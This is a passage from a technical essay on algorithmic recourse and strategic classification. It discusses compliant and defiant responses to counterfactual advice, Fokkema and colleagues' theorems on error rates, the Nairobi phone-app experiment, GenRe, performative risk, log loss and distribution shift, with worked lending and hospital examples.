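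Telling a visitor "You would have got in without the cough" explains the refusal well but is bad advice. A visitor with asthma can object that the cough has nothing to do with Covid and settle the matter with a negative test, since the hospital in the example admits anyone with a recent test certificate. But an infected visitor may respond by buying cough drops to hide the symptom, so it matters how the hospital presents the explanation. If the hospital gives it as the reason for the refusal and says plainly that hiding a cough does not make a visit safe, it has not recommended cough drops, though it should still expect some people to take them.

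In König and colleagues' example of a decision worth contesting, an event refuses someone entry because their predicted Covid risk is high. The prediction is based on the person's country of origin, which is correlated with the type of vaccine people received. Advice to get a different vaccine might lower the risk, but it would hide the fact that the country had counted against the person. König and colleagues suggest also giving such people several different explanations, including that their predicted risk would have been lower with another country of origin. They add that contesting and recourse can overlap, since a successful challenge also gets the person in.

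They also allow that gaming "may be justified when predictors perform morally questionable tasks", though they do not develop the point. Someone who hid their country of origin to get into the event would be gaming by Miller and colleagues' definition, because their true risk would not change, but few people would blame them. However, this would help only that person, and the organisers would still turn away the next visitor from the same country. A successful challenge might make the organisers change the rule.

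People often object to the institution rather than to its predictor. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), an ethnographic study of credit scoring in Nairobi, describes digital lenders accused of charging more than 100 per cent interest a year and of shaming debtors in public. Some borrowers deal with their debts by changing their SIM cards, which serve as identity cards, or by borrowing elsewhere to refinance. A new SIM card does not make anyone more likely to repay, but whether it is wrong to use one against such a lender is a moral question that cannot be determined from the sign of I(f). Miller and colleagues accept this, and cite Burrell and co-authors, who argue that controlling how an algorithm treats you can be legitimate whether or not it counts as gaming.

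### What people do with an explanation

The discussion so far rests on the assumption that people understand what a classifier rewards and act on it. Research with human participants has had mixed results, and much of it concerns what people say they would do. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a user study in which people rated from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to carry out recourse plans. Willingness fell moderately as the required change grew. The new ratings in that paper come from language models that stand in for people. According to the review in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people prefer personalised plans to generic ones and are more willing to tolerate an automated decision if the recommendation seems reasonable to them. These results do not show whether a response would be compliant or defiant, because a willing and satisfied applicant may still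 be unable to repay.

Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested how well people use an accurate explanation. They recruited 100 people on the survey platform Prolific and asked them to advise a relative on a college application. A bar chart showed how much weight an AI system gave to each part of the application. Each participant had ten hours to divide among the parts. The first four hours spent on a part each raised its score by 5 points, the next four by 2.5, and any further hours by 1. Participants saw either two parts (résumé and cover letter) or four (also an interview and a LinkedIn profile), with weights that were either similar or very different.

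| Version of the task | Participants | Best possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two parts, different weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four parts, different weights | 24 | 1 |

When the weights differed, most participants gave too little time to the part that mattered most. On average they fell short of the best answer by 2.1 hours with two parts and by 4.1 hours with four. In the hardest version, 18 of the 24 spent time on the LinkedIn profile, which was never worth it. They had a truthful chart and no evident reason to answer badly, so an institution can't infer much about applicants' intentions from what they change. An applicant who works on the wrong feature may have misread the explanation.

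The task was hypothetical and had no true label. The chart also didn't show participants whether an hour on the résumé would make their relative a stronger student or only make them look like one. Recourse advice, such as spending eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter, would have spared participants the arithmetic. But it would have given them no information about the student and less reason to think about whether the work would make the student stronger.

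Ebrahimi and colleagues show in a theoretical model that a firm can do worse when people misjudge the classifier's weights than when they respond perfectly. This can happen when more qualified applicants than unqualified ones stop short of the boundary because they think they have already done enough.

The best evidence on how people's responses to a classifier affect its accuracy comes from a field experiment in Nairobi, reported in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of their 2020 paper. The researchers gave 1,557 people a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones, much as digital lenders' apps do. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them. One weekly offer was up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, "if the app guesses you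 are a high-income earner". Other offers rewarded different predicted traits, such as intelligence. The researchers took the true answers from a survey at enrolment.

Some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess, while others also saw the formula. In one example from the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), the payment starts at 200 shillings, falls by 1 shilling for every ten texts sent and rises by 5 for every ten calls made, with a further deduction for evening texts. Participants who saw the formula also had a calculator with sliders that showed how much they would earn if they changed their behaviour. This comes close to recourse, though they had to work out for themselves which change was easiest.

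The formula for income rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. Compared with weeks without incentives, people who had not seen it made 4.7 fewer calls and sent 12.5 more texts on average, the opposite of what it rewarded. People who had seen it made 13.7 more calls and sent 17.5 fewer texts. None of these four differences is statistically significant on its own. But across all the offers, behaviour moved in the rewarded direction in 38.5 per cent of the estimates when the formula was hidden and in 75.4 per cent when it was visible. Evidently people needed to know what the classifier rewarded as well as want the money, and recourse gives them that information.

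Showing people the formula made the predictions worse. When the researchers fitted the formula by a standard method, disclosure raised the typical error in the payments by 23 per cent, from $3.78 to $4.64. When they fitted it to anticipate people's responses, the error after disclosure was $4.13, still 9 per cent above $3.78. The researchers also estimated that people at the 90th percentile of ability to respond found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th, so the app partly rewarded skill at following its formula.

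Sending fewer texts doesn't raise anyone's income, so changes like these were defiant responses in Fokkema and colleagues' sense. Björkegren and colleagues call them manipulation, and cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and took $30,000 in a day. But the participants in Nairobi had deceived nobody, because the researchers had offered them money to look like high earners and had shown some of them how to do it.

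## How much does each kind of response change the error rate?

The app in Nairobi became less accurate once people saw its formula, because they changed their phone use while their incomes stayed the same. Fokkema and colleagues prove that a good classifier usually loses accuracy even if the people who follow its advice really do change. When its advice is the easiest change that leads to acceptance, errors increase even if every response is compliant. If every response is defiant, the increase is twice as large.

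### Why both responses add errors

Theorem 1 in Fokkema and colleagues' paper concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier under 0/1 loss, so the risk is the error rate. It has two further conditions. Larger changes must cost more, so that people stop at the decision boundary, and the label probability there must be exactly one half. The error rate then rises by

- P(acts, rejected, Y = −1) − P(acts, rejected, Y = +1) if responses are defiant;
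- ½ P(acts, rejected) − P(acts, rejected, Y = +1) if responses are compliant.

"Acts" means B = 1, "rejected" refers to the original decision, and Y is the label a person has without recourse.

Both formulas can be derived from rejected people who act, since nothing changes for anyone else. Of 100 applicants in the earlier loan example, 30 would repay, so the lender makes 30 mistakes by refusing them all. Once they have acted, the lender accepts them all, and each default is a mistake. Defiant applicants default as often as before, so the lender now makes 70 mistakes. Compliant applicants become as likely to repay as people on the decision boundary, which is 50%, so the lender makes 50 mistakes.

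People whose probability of a positive label is p have an error rate of p while the classifier rejects them. Once it accepts them, their error rate is 1 − p if they defy and ½ if they comply. The increase is 1 − 2p under defiance and ½ − p under compliance, and averaging over everyone who acts gives the two formulas. Neither increase can be negative, because a Bayes-optimal classifier rejects people only where p is below one half.

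Compliance always causes half the increase in errors that defiance causes, no matter who acts or how many do, because ½ − p is half of 1 − 2p for every p. If a response has weight λ on compliance, the increase is 1 − λ/2 times the increase from defiance. The applicant who banked a bonus had λ = 0.4 and a 38 per cent chance of repaying. A hundred such applicants mean 62 mistakes, which is 32 more than before, or 0.8 times the 40 that defiance would have added.

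Genuine change adds errors because applicants who make the smallest change needed for approval stop at the boundary, where they are as likely to default as to repay. An applicant whose chance of repaying rises from 30 to 50 per cent is a better borrower but harder to classify. The increase in errors is largest for people whose rejection was most clearly correct. A hundred compliant applicants who start at 5 per cent add 45 errors, while a hundred who start at 45 per cent add only 5. A lender that advises only people near the boundary adds few errors, even if they all defy.

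### Two overlapping groups

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two equally large groups, which we can think of as applicants who would repay and those who would default. Each applicant has two features, which follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on (1, 1) for the repayers and (−1, −1) for the defaulters. Within each group, both features have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5. By symmetry, the optimal boundary is the line where the two features sum to zero.

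The error rate without recourse is Φ(−d/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and d is the distance between the two groups' centres relative to their spread. Here d is the square root of 16/3, about 2.31, so the error rate is Φ(−1.155), or 0.124. The theorem gives the other error rates if everyone the lender refuses moves to the boundary. For 1,000 applicants, the expected numbers are as follows.

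| Response | Accepted, repay | Accepted, default | Refused, would repay | Refused, would default | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recourse | 438 | 62 | 62 | 438 | 0.124 |
| All comply | 688 | 312 | 0 | 0 | 0.312 |
| Half comply, half defy | 594 | 406 | 0 | 0 | 0.406 |
| All defy | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

With full compliance, 250 of the 500 refused applicants would now default. Adding the 62 bad applicants the lender had originally accepted brings the total to 312 mistakes. Fokkema and colleagues also simulated this case, and the error rate rose from 0.11 to 0.30.

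These figures assume that all 500 refused applicants act. If each acts with the same probability, whatever their features, the increase in the error rate is proportional to that probability. If one in five acts and complies, the error rate rises from 0.124 to 0.162, which a lender might not notice.

### Classifiers that are not optimal

No real lender has the Bayes-optimal classifier. For any classifier, the change in the error rate among people who act is

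(share who would default after acting) − (share who would have repaid without acting),

because the lender's mistakes before are the good applicants it refuses, and its mistakes afterwards are the bad ones it accepts.

Theorem 2 turns this into conditions on the classifier. Under defiance, the error rate goes up whenever more than half of the people who act would have defaulted, so it is enough for the lender's refusals to be right more often than not. Under compliance, it also matters how close the classifier's boundary is to the optimal one. Suppose that the label probability everywhere on the boundary is within ε of one half. Then the error rate cannot fall if at least ½ + ε of the people who act would have defaulted. With ε = 0.1, for example, recourse cannot reduce errors as long as at least 60 per cent of these refusals were correct. (A similar theorem for log loss asks less of the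 classifier.)

Compliance can lower the error rate in two cases. In the first, the classifier has wrongly rejected a large share of the people who act. In the second, its boundary lies where most people have a favourable label, so accepting even those who only just cross it is usually correct. Both cases occur in Fokkema and colleagues' experiments.

### Experiments with simulated responses

The experiments cover only compliant responses. Three of the datasets are artificial, with two features each: Moons (two interlocking half-moons), Circles (a ring of favourable labels inside a ring of unfavourable ones) and a pair of Gaussian groups with different spreads. Fokkema and colleagues trained ten classifiers on 5,000 points each and tested them on 1,000. They moved every rejected point to the nearest accepted one and drew a new label using the known label probability at its new position. They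 ran everything ten times.

They also used three real datasets: US census records, where the task is to predict a high income, and two sets of credit records, HELOC and Give Me Credit. On these datasets, they compared three methods of finding counterfactual explanations. The last five rows of this selection use one of them, the method by Wachter and colleagues.

| Data | Classifier | Error rate without recourse | Error rate with recourse |
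|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Moons | Neural network, layers of 8 and 16 units | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Gaussians | Logistic regression | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Circles | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Circles | Logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Census | Neural network, one layer of 4 units | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Census | Naive Bayes | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Census | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.15 | 0.05 |
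| HELOC | Logistic regression | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Give Me Credit | Logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.05 |

On Moons and Gaussians, the error rate went up for all ten classifiers. On Circles, it mostly went up a little, often within the margin of error. On the census and HELOC data, it went up in most cases, but some figures are uncertain, such as the 0.27 for the small neural network, which has a margin of ±0.11.

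The results on real data are weaker evidence than they may seem, because nobody in these datasets followed any advice, so the data don't show whether a person with new features would have a high income. Fokkema and colleagues instead set aside most of the data (40,000 of the census records) to fit a model of the label probability. They then computed new features for each rejected person in the test set and drew a label from the fitted model, which makes the responses compliant by construction. The experiments therefore test how far ordinary classifiers and methods meet the conditions of the theorems, but not whether real people would comply.

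The drawn labels are also only as accurate as the fitted model, which has little data to learn from where the advice leads to unusual combinations of features. Such combinations may be common. *From Search To Sampling* (Garg, Nagalapatti and Sarawagi, 2025) also tested Wachter and colleagues' method on census data, and an outlier detector flagged about a quarter of the profiles the method recommended.

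With naive Bayes, simulated compliance with the advice gave people features that, by the fitted model's estimate, go with no better incomes than before. About 76 per cent of people in the census data have the unfavourable label, so if the classifier accepted everyone and nobody's label had changed, the error rate would be 0.76, which is the figure in the table.

### Why errors sometimes fell

Logistic regression did no better than guessing on Circles, with an error rate of 0.52, because it can only draw a straight line, and no straight line separates an inner ring from an outer one. Its line cut through both rings. Many of the rejected points lay on the outer ring, and the nearest points on the line were often inside the inner ring, where favourable labels predominate, so the misplaced line produced good advice.

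In the Give Me Credit data, 93 per cent of people have the favourable label, so a lender that accepts everyone is wrong only 7 per cent of the time. Fokkema and colleagues note that several of their classifiers did worse than this because they had not fully tuned them. Letting everybody in then reduces the number of mistakes, as with rare infections in the hospital. The settings in their appendix suggest a further reason why logistic regression did worse. They gave both classes equal total weight, so each of the rare bad borrowers counted about 14 times as much as a good one. A classifier trained this way refuses many people who would very probably repay, and even the people it only just accepts are good borrowers.

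Fokkema and colleagues suggest that the exceptions in the census data may have arisen because the classifiers were hardly better than chance at recognising unfavourable labels, but this does not fit the gradient-boosted trees, whose error rate fell from 0.15 to 0.05. With 24 per cent favourable labels and 15 per cent errors, the trees must have rejected at least 61 per cent of people, and at most a quarter of those rejections can have been wrong. A more likely cause is that the advice took people well past the boundary where favourable and unfavourable labels are equally likely. If everyone was accepted after following the advice, it must have done so, because an error rate of 0.05 means that 95 per cent had favourable labels. This is possible with decision trees because their scores change in jumps, whereas Theorem 2 covers scores that change continuously.

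### Does a higher error rate mean harm?

Fokkema and colleagues call recourse beneficial if it lowers the risk and harmful otherwise. They conclude that it is "not reliably beneficial" and, despite individual successes, consider a practice unsuitable for broad adoption unless it is beneficial nearly all the time. In *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification*, a summary for general readers, Fokkema (2023) says that more people will default on average.

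In the Gaussian example, full compliance raises defaults from 62 to 312, but it also raises the number of repaid loans from 438 to 688. Of the 250 additional repaid loans, 62 go to good applicants whom the lender had wrongly refused and 188 to people who would have defaulted before they changed. Errors also rise by 188, because a compliant person who starts at label probability p and stops at one half adds ½ − p to both the expected number of errors and the expected number of people who would repay. For people who stop at the boundary, the harm from recourse, as Fokkema and colleagues define it, therefore equals the improvement in their probability of repaying.

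The error rate consists of bad applicants accepted plus good applicants refused. Since the good applicants refused are all the good applicants minus those accepted,

error rate = share of good applicants − (share good and accepted − share bad and accepted).

The difference in brackets is what a lender earns if each repaid loan brings in 1 and each default costs 1. *To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference as the institution's utility and shows that accepting one more person changes it by 2q − 1 on average, where q is the person's probability of a positive label after acting. For someone who complies and stops at the boundary, q is one half, so the change is zero.

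In the Gaussian example, the lender earns 438 − 62 = 376 before the advice, 688 − 312 = 376 after full compliance, and 500 − 500 = 0 under defiance. The error rate more than doubles under both responses. Compliance also produces enough additional good applicants to offset the additional errors, whereas under defiance the number of good applicants stays the same, so every additional error reduces the lender's earnings.

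The conclusion is therefore much better founded for defiant responses than for compliant ones. With a reasonably accurate classifier, defiance adds mistakes and leaves nobody more likely to repay. Whether compliance harms applicants depends on how bad a default is for them compared with the benefit of a loan. In the example, all 500 people who act get loans, and 250 repay while 250 default. If a default harms them more than a repaid loan helps them, the advice is bad for them on average, even though it makes them more likely to repay. The error rate doesn't measure these harms and benefits. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that one could add the effort of following the advice to the risk, which would make recourse look even worse, but this would count people's effort without counting what they gain from it.

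Two years later, König and colleagues, including Fokkema, described the result as a loss of accuracy "from the modeler's point of view". They recommend recourse advice that acts only on causes of the true label. Fokkema's summary suggests that counterfactual explanations may still be useful for understanding a classifier when nobody needs to act on them.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

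A bank usually loses more from a default than from turning away a good customer. If it loses three times as much, it should accept applicants whose probability of repaying is at least 75 per cent, where the expected loss from accepting (3 × 0.25) equals the expected loss from refusing (0.75). Suppose a hundred applicants each start with a 30 per cent probability of repaying, follow the recourse advice, and raise that probability to exactly 75 per cent. The number of mistakes falls from 30 (good customers refused) to 25 (defaulters accepted). But the weighted loss rises from 30 to 75, because each default counts three times.

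So the same honest improvement lowers the error rate and raises the bank's loss. The loss increases by 45, the number of people who have become good borrowers, because it includes every good borrower the bank turns away, and the bank could now turn away 75 instead of 30. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 3, the bank's profit from these applicants is 75 − 75 = 0, as it was when it refused them all. If they defy, the weighted loss is 3 × 70 = 210. Unequal costs therefore change the result under compliance and make defiance even more expensive for the bank.

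Fokkema and colleagues leave the case where users and institutions have different losses to future work. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (Olckers and Walsh, 2023) partly addresses this case by giving the lender and the applicant separate payoffs. In one example, a good applicant earns the lender 1 and a bad one costs it 1.5. Without recourse, the lender accepts applicants who are at least 60 per cent likely to be good. If it can also accept people on condition that they first meet a requirement, such as paying off debt, it does so for applicants between 36.2 and 66.1 per cent. Within that range, applicants below 60 per cent gain a chance of acceptance, while the rest lose because they would otherwise have been accepted without conditions.

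The lender profits partly because meeting the requirement makes applicants more valuable, and partly because good applicants find it easier to meet. Theorem 1 leaves out this second effect, since in Fokkema and colleagues' model the chance that someone acts depends only on their features. Suppose all 30 good applicants among our hundred meet a requirement, but only 10 of the 70 bad ones do. The lender then accepts 40 people and makes 10 mistakes instead of 30, although nobody's label has changed. Advice can therefore make a classifier more accurate if people who would default find it hard to follow, but not if anyone can follow it, as with taking cough drops.

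Olckers and Walsh give the real example of Path to Apple Card, a programme that sets personal targets for some rejected applicants. One applicant had to pay off a closed card and cut their credit card debt from over $4,000 to under $670 in four months. By January 2024, Apple had approved more than 200,000 people who completed the programme. That figure doesn't show how many of them went on to repay, but targets like these are harder to fake than a bank balance, which an applicant can raise with borrowed money.

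### Advice that goes past the boundary

If the problem with compliance is that people stop at the boundary, where they are as likely to default as to repay, the advice could send them further. To keep the error rate from rising, it must send them to a point where the share who default is no larger than the share the lender had wrongly refused. In the Gaussian example, 62 of the 500 refused applicants, or 12.4 per cent, would have repaid, so the advice must take people to where they have an 87.6 per cent chance of repaying. That point is almost three quarters of the way from the boundary to the centre of the good group. To reach it, the average refused applicant would have to travel about two thirds further than to reach the boundary.

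Greater depth does not reduce the errors caused by defiance, because a defiant person's label probability is the same wherever they end up. If half of the applicants defy even this more demanding advice, the error rate is 0.312, the same as if everyone complied and stopped at the boundary.

Fokkema and colleagues note that some methods already recommend points further inside the accepted region, for example to keep the advice realistic. But these methods do not account for the label probability at those points, so if they avoid an increase in risk, it is "by luck, but not by design".

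Garg and colleagues have since proposed a method that uses labels. They cite the finding that advice requiring only small changes tends to leave people near the decision boundary, and train a model called GenRe to recommend profiles resembling those of real people who had the favourable label and whom the classifier accepted with some confidence. They compared it with older methods on the census data, HELOC and the criminal justice dataset COMPAS. Since they could not observe new labels either, they used the predictions of a separate classifier, a random forest, in place of true labels. They counted advice as valid if the random forest gave the recommended profile the favourable label.

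| Method | Census: cost, valid | HELOC: cost, valid | COMPAS: cost, valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 0.31, 51% | 0.79, 35% | 0.20, 59% |
| ROAR (safety margin against changes in the classifier) | 10.17, 96% | 9.64, 47% | 4.01, 87% |
| Nearest confidently accepted person with a favourable label | 0.47, 85% | 1.57, 96% | 0.45, 99% |
| GenRe | 0.69, 100% | 2.01, 100% | 0.51, 99% |

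Wachter and colleagues' method worked about half the time, as expected of advice that stops at the decision boundary. GenRe's advice was nearly always valid but required changes more than twice as large. Copying the nearest suitable person worked almost as well as GenRe on two of the three datasets. A safety margin alone was not enough, since ROAR's advice required far larger changes than any other method's and still failed more than half the time on HELOC.

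"Valid" here means only that the random forest classifies the new profile favourably. A label probability of just over one half can be enough, well short of the 87.6 per cent in the Gaussian example. In their comparison with nearest neighbours, Garg and colleagues required a confidence of more than 70 per cent. If people in the Gaussian example complied and stopped at a label probability of exactly 70 per cent, the error rate would be 0.212, which is better than 0.312 but still well above the original 0.124. But the lender would earn 788 − 212 = 576 instead of 376, so it could welcome this advice despite the additional errors.

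More demanding advice also gives people a stronger reason to look for a way round it. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a rejected person can either make the recommended change or misreport their features by copying a profile that the classifier is known to accept, and chooses whichever is easier. People also share their recommendations with others. The simulations used data on law students, incomes and German credit. As the institution gave advice to a larger share of rejected people, fewer of them made the real change and more copied. Subsidies reversed this, and when they made the real change free, everyone chose it.

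*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model in which populations of users and institutions adapt to each other over time. It assumes that institutions offering recourse can also detect cheating, in which case recourse can lead all the unqualified users to improve. Qualified users are still burdened, because they too have to adapt to be accepted.

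## What does a measured accuracy mean once people respond?

Before a lender puts a classifier into use, it usually sets aside some past applicants as a test set, compares the predictions for them with what they went on to do, and reports the share that were correct. None of these people had received advice from the new classifier. The result therefore estimates the risk without recourse, whereas the lender's losses will depend on the risk with recourse. Fokkema and colleagues write the two as

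R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X₀), Y)], with (X₀, Y) from P,

R_Q(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) from Q,

where ℓ is the loss. The classifier f affects R_Q in two ways, through its predictions and through Q itself, because f determines who receives advice and what it recommends.

In the earlier example with two overlapping groups, R_P is 12.4 per cent, and R_Q is 31.2 per cent if everyone acts and complies, or 50 per cent if everyone defies. A test set of 1,000 past applicants would estimate R_P to within about two percentage points. A million would estimate it more precisely, but R_P would still be the wrong figure for predicting the lender's losses.

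Past applicants may also have responded to the classifier the lender used before. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* writes D(θ) for the population that results from using a model with parameters θ, and Risk(θ, D(θ′)) for the risk of model θ on the population that results from using model θ′. A test set collected under the old model θ′ estimates Risk(θ, D(θ′)) for a new model θ. After deploying θ, the lender will face Risk(θ, D(θ)), which the survey calls the *performative risk*.

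### What the lender has to record

To estimate the risk with recourse, the lender needs the new features and later labels of a representative sample of applicants. To find out why the risk has changed, it also needs to know who acted on advice.

Once people start to reapply, a share α of the lender's data comes from the original population and 1 − α from rejected people who have acted, in the notation of König and colleagues. In the two-group example, the error rate among the returning applicants is 50 per cent if they comply and 87.6 per cent if they defy. If a fifth of all applications come from people who complied, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 12.4 + 0.2 × 50 = 19.9 per cent. If a tenth come from people who defied, it is 0.9 × 12.4 + 0.1 × 87.6, which is also 19.9 per cent. Even a lender that knew every label could not tell these cases apart without a record of who had acted. It would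 also need their original features, because compliance and defiance are defined by comparing the new label frequency with the frequencies at both the old and the new features.

An institution sees people's new features when they reapply, but it learns their labels later. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that a lender may have to wait several years to observe defaults, and that an institution with a reliable automatic way to determine labels would not need a classifier. A hospital that tested every visitor for Covid would not need a symptom check, but a hospital that uses one can measure its accuracy by testing only a random sample of visitors.

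According to the survey, there is no known dataset that records how people responded to each of a series of deployed models. Most experiments in this area add simulated responses to existing data. The field experiment in Nairobi came close to producing such a dataset, but its income figures dated from enrolment, so it would not have revealed any compliant response.

### The labels of rejected people

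A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it lends them money. It therefore observes how many people default after acting on its advice, but not how many of those who acted would have repaid without doing so, because it refused them at first. The change in the error rate depends on both numbers.

Suppose a hundred refused applicants follow the advice and 38 of them repay. The lender knows from its past loans that people who had the new features all along repay half the time. To tell whether following the advice made the applicants more likely to repay, it would also need to know how many of the hundred would have repaid without following it.

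| Would have repaid without acting | Weight on compliance (λ) | Increase in mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6 | 42 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 32 |
| 38 | 0 | 24 |

If 38 of them would have repaid anyway, the response was defiant and the advice achieved nothing. If only 20 would have, the advice moved them more than halfway to compliance. The lender adds the most mistakes in the case where the advice helped most, because its refusals had been most accurate there.

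The classifier's score for these people is a poor substitute for their missing repayment rate. If the lender trained the classifier only on loans it had granted, the score for people it always refuses is an extrapolation. The lender can estimate the rate more reliably by lending to some refused applicants, chosen at random, without giving them any advice. A hundred such loans would give the repayment rate to within about nine percentage points. If 30 per cent repaid, the loans would cost the lender 40, counting a gain of 1 for each repaid loan and a loss of 1 for each default.

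### Why log loss cannot separate the responses

Many classifiers give a probability g(x) of the favourable label and accept people for whom it is at least one half. A common measure of their error is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the actual outcome. If it gave an applicant a 30 per cent chance of repaying, the loss is ln(1/0.3) = 1.204 if the applicant repays and ln(1/0.7) = 0.357 if not. When g(x) is one half, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693, whether or not the applicant repays.

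Theorem 3 of Fokkema and colleagues follows from this. It assumes that the score changes continuously with the features and that people who act stop at the decision boundary, where the score is one half. Everybody who acts then has a loss of exactly ln 2 afterwards, and nobody else's loss changes, so

R_Q(g) − R_P(g) = P(acts, rejected) × (ln 2 − average log loss of these people before they act).

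The labels people have after acting do not appear in this formula. Recourse raises the log loss or leaves it unchanged exactly when the average in the brackets is at most ln 2, whether responses are compliant or defiant. The theorem holds for any loss that treats the two labels alike at a score of one half, such as the squared error, which is always one quarter at that score.

Take a hundred refused applicants with a score of 0.3, of whom 30 would repay.

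| | Before acting | After complying | After defying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Would repay | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Error rate | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Average log loss | 0.611 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The log loss rises by the same modest amount under compliance and defiance, so a lender that monitors only the log loss cannot tell them apart. But among the people who acted, 50 per cent repay under compliance and 30 per cent under defiance. With a hundred people, the standard error of the repayment rate is about five percentage points, so a 20-point gap is easy to detect. For people who started at 45 per cent, the gap is only 5 points, and the lender would need about 1,600 of them for an equally clear result.

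The log loss can even improve while the decisions get worse. Suppose the classifier is overconfident and gives the same hundred applicants a score of 0.05, although 30 of them would repay. Their average log loss is 0.935, mainly because of the heavy penalty for each of the 30. If they all follow the advice and defy, their scores rise to one half and the log loss falls to 0.693, because one half is closer than 0.05 to their actual repayment rate of 30 per cent. But the lender now accepts everyone, so the error rate rises from 30 to 70 per cent.

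The log loss becomes informative again if the advice takes people past the boundary. At a score of 0.7, the log loss is 0.611 if the score is accurate for people who have complied, so that 70 per cent of them repay, and 0.950 if their repayment rate is still 30 per cent.

### Two kinds of shift

The lender can also look at how the relation between features and labels has changed. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (*A Tale of Two Shifts*) distinguish a shift in p(x), the distribution of the features, from a shift in p(y | x), the distribution of labels among people with given features. Any response changes p(x), but whether p(y | x) also changes depends on how people respond.

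If people defy, the label probability at a point x′ after the response is the average of p(y | x) over everyone now at x′, where x is each person's starting point. If they comply, p(y | x) stays the same and only the distribution of x changes, which statisticians call *covariate shift*.

Suppose 30 of 100 people with a balance of $25,000 repay, and 50 of 100 people with a balance of $30,000 repay. Everyone in the first group then moves up to $30,000. The repayment rates depend on whether the lender groups people by their old balance or their new one.

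| Group | Before | All defy | All comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had $25,000 originally | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Had $30,000 originally | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Have $30,000 now | 50% | 40% | 50% |

This table resolves the conflict, mentioned earlier, between Horowitz and Rosenfeld's result and the summary of it by König and colleagues, in which improvement alters P(Y | X) and gaming does not. The summary is correct if X means people's original features, as in the top row, where defiance leaves the repayment rate at 30 per cent and compliance changes it. But Horowitz and Rosenfeld define the relation after the response in terms of the new features, which are also what the classifier receives. Under that definition, used in the bottom row, defiance changes the relation and compliance preserves it, so the summary reverses their result. The running example in the same paper by König and colleagues fits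 the original result, because GitHub activity stops predicting programming skill once many applicants inflate it.

A lender that already knows the response type needs fewer new labels. If it knows that people will defy, and which of them will move where, it can calculate the 40 per cent in advance from its old data. If it knows that they will comply, the old relation still holds, but the advice may lead people to combinations of features that few past applicants had. The lender's estimate of the relation is poor for those combinations, so new labels help improve it.

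Most real cases will be mixed, and for these Horowitz and Rosenfeld derive a correction factor ν, which measures how common each hidden cause is among the people now at x′ relative to the whole population. They say covariate shift approximately holds when ν is close to one, but this also requires that the hidden causes were unrelated to the features at the start. In the earlier example, a fifth of the people with the smaller balance had careful habits, as did four fifths of those with the larger one. If the two groups are equally large and everyone ends up with the larger balance, half of the people there are careful, the same as in the whole population, so ν is exactly one. But the newcomers repay 38 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent, so the repayment rate at the larger balance has fallen from 50 to 44 per cent.

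Wrong assumptions about how people will respond can make a classifier look much more accurate than it is. In the spam simulation mentioned earlier, Horowitz and Rosenfeld compared each method's actual accuracy with its "perceived" accuracy, which is the accuracy it would have if its own assumptions were correct.

| What the method allows for | Perceived accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 91.2% | 75.4% |
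| Changed features, fixed labels | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Changed features and changed labels | 97.1% | 92.4% |
| The same, with the true rule for labels | 93.5% | 93.5% |

Allowing for changed labels improved actual accuracy by more than eight points, but perceived accuracy was still almost five points too high because the method had to estimate how labels respond. Only the method with the true rule had no gap between perceived and actual accuracy, and no lender has that rule. The size of the gaps depends on the simulation's setup, including the choice of which features are causes.

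### Before-and-after records

Plečko and colleagues show how little data from before the response can reveal about an individual. Their example has a variable X that is 0 or 1, a score W, and a classifier that accepts people if W is at least 1. Think of X as having taken a course. In both of two models, the score of somebody who has not taken it is W = U, where U follows a standard normal distribution. For somebody who has taken it, the score is

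W = 1 + U in model A,

W = 1 − U in model B.

Because U is as likely to be positive as negative, the scores of people who have taken the course have the same distribution in both models. An experiment that sent randomly chosen people on the course and recorded their scores afterwards would also fail to distinguish the models, since half of these people would pass the threshold under each. But the models give opposite predictions for a person with X = 0 and W = 0.5: the course raises this person's score to 1.5 under model A and leaves it at 0.5 under model B.

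The outcome in this example is the classifier's decision, but the same argument applies if W determines the true label. Suppose people repay exactly when W is at least 1. Then the course would turn this person into someone who repays only if model A is right, and no data on separate people could show which model is right.

Records of the same people before and after the course can show which model is right. If people who started at 0.5 end up at 1.5, model A is right, as long as U has stayed the same. If U takes a completely new value, both models give everyone an even chance of passing, and the difference between them no longer matters for advice. For cases where U changes only partly, Plečko and colleagues divide the unobserved factors into a fixed part and a part that takes new values.

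They work this out for the student who retakes an exam. The score is

T = X + 2 × ability − stress + sleep,

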